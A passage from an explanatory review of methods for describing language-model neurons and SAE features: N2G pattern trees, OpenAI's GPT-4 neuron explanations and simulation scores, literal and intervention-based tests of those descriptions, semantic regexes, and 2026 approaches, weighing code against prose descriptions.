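They compared N2G with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten texts. One stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. The other stores each token together with the five tokens before it. The table gives the average F1 for each layer:

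| Layer | N2G | Single-token lookup | Lookup with five tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G did best in every layer, but its advantage was about 0.10 in the last two. In layer 0, the single-token lookup table had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.45. The lookup table with context had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.13, because the same six tokens rarely recur exactly. N2G had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.84 in layer 0, but these fell to 0.38 and 0.68 by layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts, which appear in many different words and contexts.

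Every test text was one of the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, so these scores do not come from the test that Nanda described. Oversampling firings raises precision, as in the earlier example. Suppose that in ten texts of 1,024 tokens each, a neuron fires 20 times, and its tree catches 17 of these and makes 8 false matches, for a precision of 0.68. If the neuron fires this strongly only once per 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and false matches are as frequent as before, precision falls to about 0.10. The real fall would probably be smaller, since ordinary text contains fewer of the tokens in the tree. Measuring it would require running the trees on random text, which would take little compute.

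Foote and colleagues write that they computed the scores only on tokens where the neuron fired. Taken literally, this would leave no false matches to count, so precision would always be 1. They presumably mean that they ignored the many tokens where the neuron and the tree were both off.

### What the trees can and cannot express

Trees are easy to search, so Foote and colleagues looked for ones related to import statements. They found neurons that respond to the syntax of Go and Python, and one in layer 4 that responds to imports of popular Python packages. They also compared every pair of trees and found 60 pairs that shared more than 90% of their tokens, including a neuron in layer 1 and one in layer 4 with identical trees. A polysemantic neuron can show up as a tree with separate pieces. One tree had three pieces, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

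A wildcard in N2G stands for exactly one token, so an N2G tree cannot express "anywhere earlier in the text". For example, one neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles", but its activation also depends on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names for animal families. The distance between the two varies, and the tree needs a separate path for each distance, so it misses any distance that did not occur in its examples. An ordinary regex can cover every distance with `.*`.

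The trees also fail to capture repetition. Foote and colleagues searched for trees in which the same token appeared both as context and as the firing token, and found a neuron that seems to fire on any repeated sequence, of the form "ab…ab". Its tree is a collection of unrelated words, and a person has to recognise what they have in common. A few lines of code could check whether the current token and the one before it have already appeared together, even for words that were not in the examples. Nobody appears to have scored such a program on this neuron, though the neuron would be a good candidate for problem 1.8.

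### Patterns for SAE features

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used an improved version of N2G to evaluate SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. They wanted to measure precision, which requires checking an explanation on text where the feature is mostly off, and it was too expensive to have GPT-4 predict activations on that much text from a one-sentence explanation.

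They also built each pattern from up to 16 activations drawn at random from all those above zero, rather than from the top examples, and measured recall on another 16. Their version also checks whether the pattern depends on the position in the text. Results varied widely between features. One pattern they show had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. Patterns worked best for SAEs with many features, of which only a few are active at a time.

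Gao and colleagues then replaced the real feature activations with N2G's predictions, rebuilt the model's internal vector from them and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. Before doing so, they multiplied each feature's predictions by a constant:

c = E[s × a] ÷ E[s²]

where s is N2G's prediction, a is the real activation and E is the average over a training set of tokens. This is the constant that minimises the average squared error between c × s and a. The patterns accounted for more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did.

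Unlike F1, this test weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions, so a false match on a feature with little influence barely affects the score. The same procedure would work for neurons, with a program's output replacing their activations. But the score covers all the features together, so it can be good even when many patterns fit badly. Gao and colleagues concluded that N2G captures only very simple patterns, and called for more expressive methods whose precision can still be measured with little compute.

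### Programs written by language models

Language models that write code could supply such programs. The programs could use loops, counters and long word lists, and would take as little computation to run as ones written by a person. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this idea on more than 2,000 artificial functions, including 1,000 on numbers and 1,000 on strings. The language model chooses inputs to a function whose code it cannot see, observes the outputs and then describes the function. For numbers and strings, it also writes a program that should behave the same way. Because the researchers know the real code, they can check the answer exactly.

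A program for a numeric function passed if its average squared error was less than a tenth of the function's average squared value. A program for a string function had to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. GPT-4's programs passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, and GPT-3.5's for 12% and 13%. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions in words scored 82%, but on an easier test, in which another language model used the description to pick the function's real output from three options.

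A mistake by GPT-4 shows why the programs need testing. It was investigating a function that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input increases. It tried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs showed the drop between about 5 and 7, but the program it wrote put the drop between −6 and 0. Running the program on those same inputs would have exposed the mistake.

The scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are far better programmers. The tasks also differ from problem 1.8. Most string functions in FIND turn one string into another, for example by reversing "apple", whereas a neuron gives a number for each token. Schwettmann and colleagues included artificial neurons that respond to concepts such as road transport, but asked for descriptions of them in words rather than code. Artificial functions also have exact correct descriptions,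 which real neurons may not have.

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which a language model writes executable code for real neurons, although one may well exist. *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, uses several language-model agents to explain real neurons in sentences rather than code. Some of these explanations would be easy to turn into programs. For example, one neuron is described as responding to the "#" that starts a Python comment, and a language model could turn that description into a few lines of code and test it on millions of tokens. Another neuron is described as activating on code with syntax or logic errors. A parser could find the syntax errors, but no short program can recognise faulty logic in general.

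## When the pattern has to be described in words

Patterns that no short program can capture can be described in words instead. In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write and test descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

### How OpenAI scored its descriptions

The method has three steps:

1. **Describe the neuron.** GPT-2 XL processes a large set of excerpts from its training data. GPT-4 then receives the five excerpts in which the neuron's activation peaks highest, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each, and writes a short description.
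2. **Predict its activations.** In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the description and ten new excerpts, five with very high activations and five random. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. **Compare.** The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations across all the tokens in the ten excerpts.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the first step is to search 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each for top examples. That is 3.84 million tokens, but the score is based on about 640.

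Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but considered most of those neurons uninteresting. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons at random from every layer and got an average score of about 0.12, using GPT-3.5 to make the predictions. Scores were lower for larger models, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. OpenAI could raise a score by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and revise the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

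OpenAI also compared its descriptions with a single-token lookup table, a very simple program like the one Foote and colleagues used as a baseline for N2G, but with each token's average activation instead of its highest. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores were generally low and fell in deeper layers. If a description clearly outscores the table, the neuron probably depends on context. OpenAI credits its researcher Dan Mossing with finding many non-trivial neurons this way, including some for similes. The table is also a sensible minimum for problem 1.8, because a regex that can't beat it adds nothing to a list of tokens.

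Some of the scores may be low because the explanations describe single neurons. In another experiment, OpenAI started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's predictions better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is guaranteed because the procedure directly maximises the score. Still, the gap suggests that the layer contains easily described patterns that no single neuron isolates.

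The choice of excerpts affects the scores too. Since half of them have very high activations, a prediction can do well by telling the two halves apart, without picking out the right tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 400 of the neurons. OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first, so Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest. The rule's score averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's averaged 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this trick because it hadn't seen the order, but the result shows that a score of 0.2 doesn't require any knowledge of the neuron.

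The descriptions do contain some information. A newer commercial model, Jev, averaged 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons. Chen recommends publishing the best score that a rule can get without reading the description. Similarly, someone testing a program could also score it against randomly chosen neurons from the same layer.

### Testing a description literally

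In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took each description to mean that the neuron fires on all the text described and on nothing else. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 in OpenAI's data whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. To check whether a neuron fired on all the text described, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To check whether it fired on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text on which it fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered that text. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes involved spelling, because it has no direct access to the characters in a token, so they used a regex-based program for descriptions about spelling.

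Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Within this group, simulation score and F1 had a correlation of only −0.1, although the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would make a correlation hard to detect.

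These error rates may be somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which probably lowers recall. The test sentences were also a deliberate mixture, so the rates don't measure how often the descriptions would be wrong on ordinary text.

Huang and colleagues explain how a description can be half wrong and still get a near-perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A million tokens would make 15,625 64-token excerpts, about 16 of them with "2001". Running a regex for the two years on all of that text would reveal the mistake.

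### Testing what the neuron does

OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The regex `\.` would predict either neuron's activations perfectly. The text and a neuron's input weights determine when it fires, but its effect on the model depends on its output weights, which comparing activations does not test. Two neurons could have identical activations on every token but push the model's predictions in opposite directions, and a neuron whose output weights were all zero would have no effect at all. Even if a program predicts the activations perfectly, a second test is therefore needed to change the activation and observe what the model does.

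Huang and colleagues did this with interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one input to another. For a base input b and a source input s, the neuron passes if

output on b, with the neuron set to its value on s = output on s

For example, b could be "The year after 2023 is" and s could be "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, copying its activation from s to b should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001.

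They ran this test on unit conversion, number comparison, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer and copied the activations of the top few per cent together. Ranking by OpenAI's descriptions and scores worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, except for descriptions about numbers, which did slightly better. Ranking by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the relevant tokens worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

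That last ranking is close to what a tester would get by scoring a word-list program against every neuron, so the result is encouraging for the use of programs. However, the ranking had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which copying a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer in the expected way.

Copying activations between a text containing 2023 and one containing 2000 is a demanding test of a neuron that only detects years. The neuron's activation may be the same for both, so copying it would change nothing even if the model relies on the neuron to recognise a year. For a yes-or-no program, it makes more sense to copy activations between a text that matches and a similar one that doesn't.

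OpenAI had used a different intervention, ablation scoring, to check its simulation scores. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations ÷ change with the neuron fixed at its average)

The change is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token predictions. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations can replace the real ones without affecting the output, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that, since ablation scoring takes a lot of compute.

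Ablation scoring also works for programs, and shows whether a program's errors affect the model's output. But a program that predicted every activation exactly would score 1 for any neuron with some effect on the output, whatever that effect was. To find out what the neuron contributes, researchers still have to change its activation to something other than the predicted value.

### Semantic regexes

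Huang and colleagues also objected to the wording of the descriptions. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", which is vague. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggested that a programming language might be a better medium.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a compromise between code and prose. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and designed a small language for the patterns they saw:

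| Part | Example | What it matches | Equivalent in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" | An ordinary regex |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" | A list of word forms |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in a category, such as "red" and "blue" | A word list, if the category is small |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" | A classifier that recognises political text |

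As in a regex, parts can follow one another, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes a part optional. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` describes a feature that activates on "expected to" and its variants.

Semantic regexes describe a feature in a structured language, but a program can't execute them like ordinary regexes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes each one from the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly, and in the evaluation it also judges whether a piece of text matches. Boggust and colleagues say the language could describe neurons too, but they tested it only on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

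Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with prose descriptions from two existing prompts, on 100 features per layer in each of three sets of SAEs. One prompt follows OpenAI's format, with an activation beside every token, and the other marks the activating tokens within normal text. They conclude that semantic regexes were about as accurate as prose, but the statistical support varies by measure. When testing whether text generated from a description activates the feature, they showed that semantic regexes were no more than 5% worse than prose in all three sets. On two measures of whether a description matches text known to activate the feature, they showed this in only one set each.

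In fuzzing, one of the other measures, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description. This measure may be unreliable. When Chen reconstructed Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small features, answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. Boggust and colleagues also took their activating text from Neuronpedia, but they built their own tests, which may not have this flaw. If they do, it would probably affect the scores of prose descriptions and semantic regexes alike.

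The clearest benefits were in length and consistency:

| | Semantic regex | Prose, OpenAI's format | Prose, marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Identical descriptions from different samples of a feature's activating text | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0% |

The consistency figures come from only five features per layer of GPT-2 small, with five descriptions of each.

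Boggust and colleagues also gave descriptions of features to 24 AI experts at their own institution. For each description, they asked for three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with semantic regexes than with the longer kind of prose. One prose description mentioned "hours in the 'p.m.' format", and a participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". The feature does not activate without it, and everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included it. But the brevity of a semantic regex could also mislead participants. `[:field days of the week:]` led them to write single words such as "Monday", when that feature activated strongly only on days within full sentences.

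Many semantic regexes could become real programs with little work. The regular expression `\bexpect(s|ed|ing)? to\b` covers the "expected to" example without calling GPT-4o-mini. This should work best in early layers, where Boggust and colleagues found more single-part descriptions. Descriptions for later layers were longer and used more fields, some of which would be hard to turn into word lists.

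### Neuron descriptions in 2026

A semantic regex for a polysemantic neuron has to list unrelated alternatives, and it quickly becomes unreadable. *NeuronScope* instead gives each neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o drafts a broad description from the top examples and splits it into separate conditions. Software groups conditions with similar meanings, and GPT-4o then revises one description per group for up to five rounds, using the simulation score as feedback. These revisions raised average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

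These scores aren't comparable with the much lower 0.16 for GPT-2 XL, because *NeuronScope* covers only the 200 neurons per layer that fired most often and collects text that activates them strongly. The number of meanings found per neuron also depends on the method. *NeuronScope* averaged between two and six, while *DUNE* (2026) split each of three neurons in a small Gemma model into 19 to 24 subunits.

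Another approach starts from the neuron's weights and needs no text to find the patterns. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiply a weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme values and the rest do not, the distribution has high kurtosis, and the vector probably represents one concept. For a neuron with weights w, they search for a nearby vector v that minimises

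loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token values) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours a vector that picks out a few tokens, the second keeps it close to the neuron's own weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Each new search excludes the tokens already found, for 50 searches in all.

In a test of the results, a language model described each vector and wrote examples that did and did not fit the description. The neuron activated more strongly on the fitting examples for 46–71% of the vectors, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. Passing this test is much easier than firing on all of the described text and nothing else. But each vector comes with a list of tokens, which a tester could use as the first draft of a program.

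Other researchers first look for the neurons that matter to a particular behaviour, then read their descriptions. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer.

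They then tested one neuron from the capital group, described as 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', on 50 such questions. Scaling this neuron's activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. So a single neuron can affect the output in line with its description, which Huang and colleagues had not managed to show in GPT-2 XL. But Arora and colleagues chose this neuron for its influence, so the result is only weak evidence of how often a good description goes with a clear effect. They also say that automatic descriptions need to improve.

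*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) extends the search to groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. In one example, the model's prediction stayed largely the same after all MLP neurons in six layers were removed except six such neurons and four that are always on. Six neurons are few enough for someone to write and test a program for each, and their effect on the output is already known.

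### Choosing between code and words

Cost used to be a strong argument against descriptions in words. OpenAI's original prompt averages 2,338 tokens per neuron before any scoring, and EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for the 1.5 million GPT-2 SAE features it studied. Its own method cut this to $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the language model. Writing a description is now cheap and may well cost less than the time a person needs to write and revise a regex. Testing the description is still expensive, so researchers use small samples in which rare mistakes don't show up.

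Words can describe some patterns that a regex or short program can't, such as sarcasm. But a program can still describe a neuron that responds to several different patterns, as long as each one is simple enough to be one alternative in a regex.

Language models are also less repeatable than programs. When Chen had Jev score the same inputs twice, fewer than 10% of its token-level predictions were identical, although the two sets had a correlation of over 0.99. The consistency figures above suggest that different descriptions of the same neuron are a bigger problem. Two people could also write different regexes for one neuron, but it's easy to run both and list every token where the outputs differ.

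Code helps most when a description is ambiguous. OpenAI's description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could mean `[.?!]` or `\.`, and scoring both would show which fits the neuron better. An earlier method described one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B as activating on certain American cities, often ones with universities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. The last includes almost everything in the other two. A tester could score three programs against the neuron, matching "Rolla", a list of university towns and a list of all towns respectively, to see how much precision each wider list loses and how much recall it gains.
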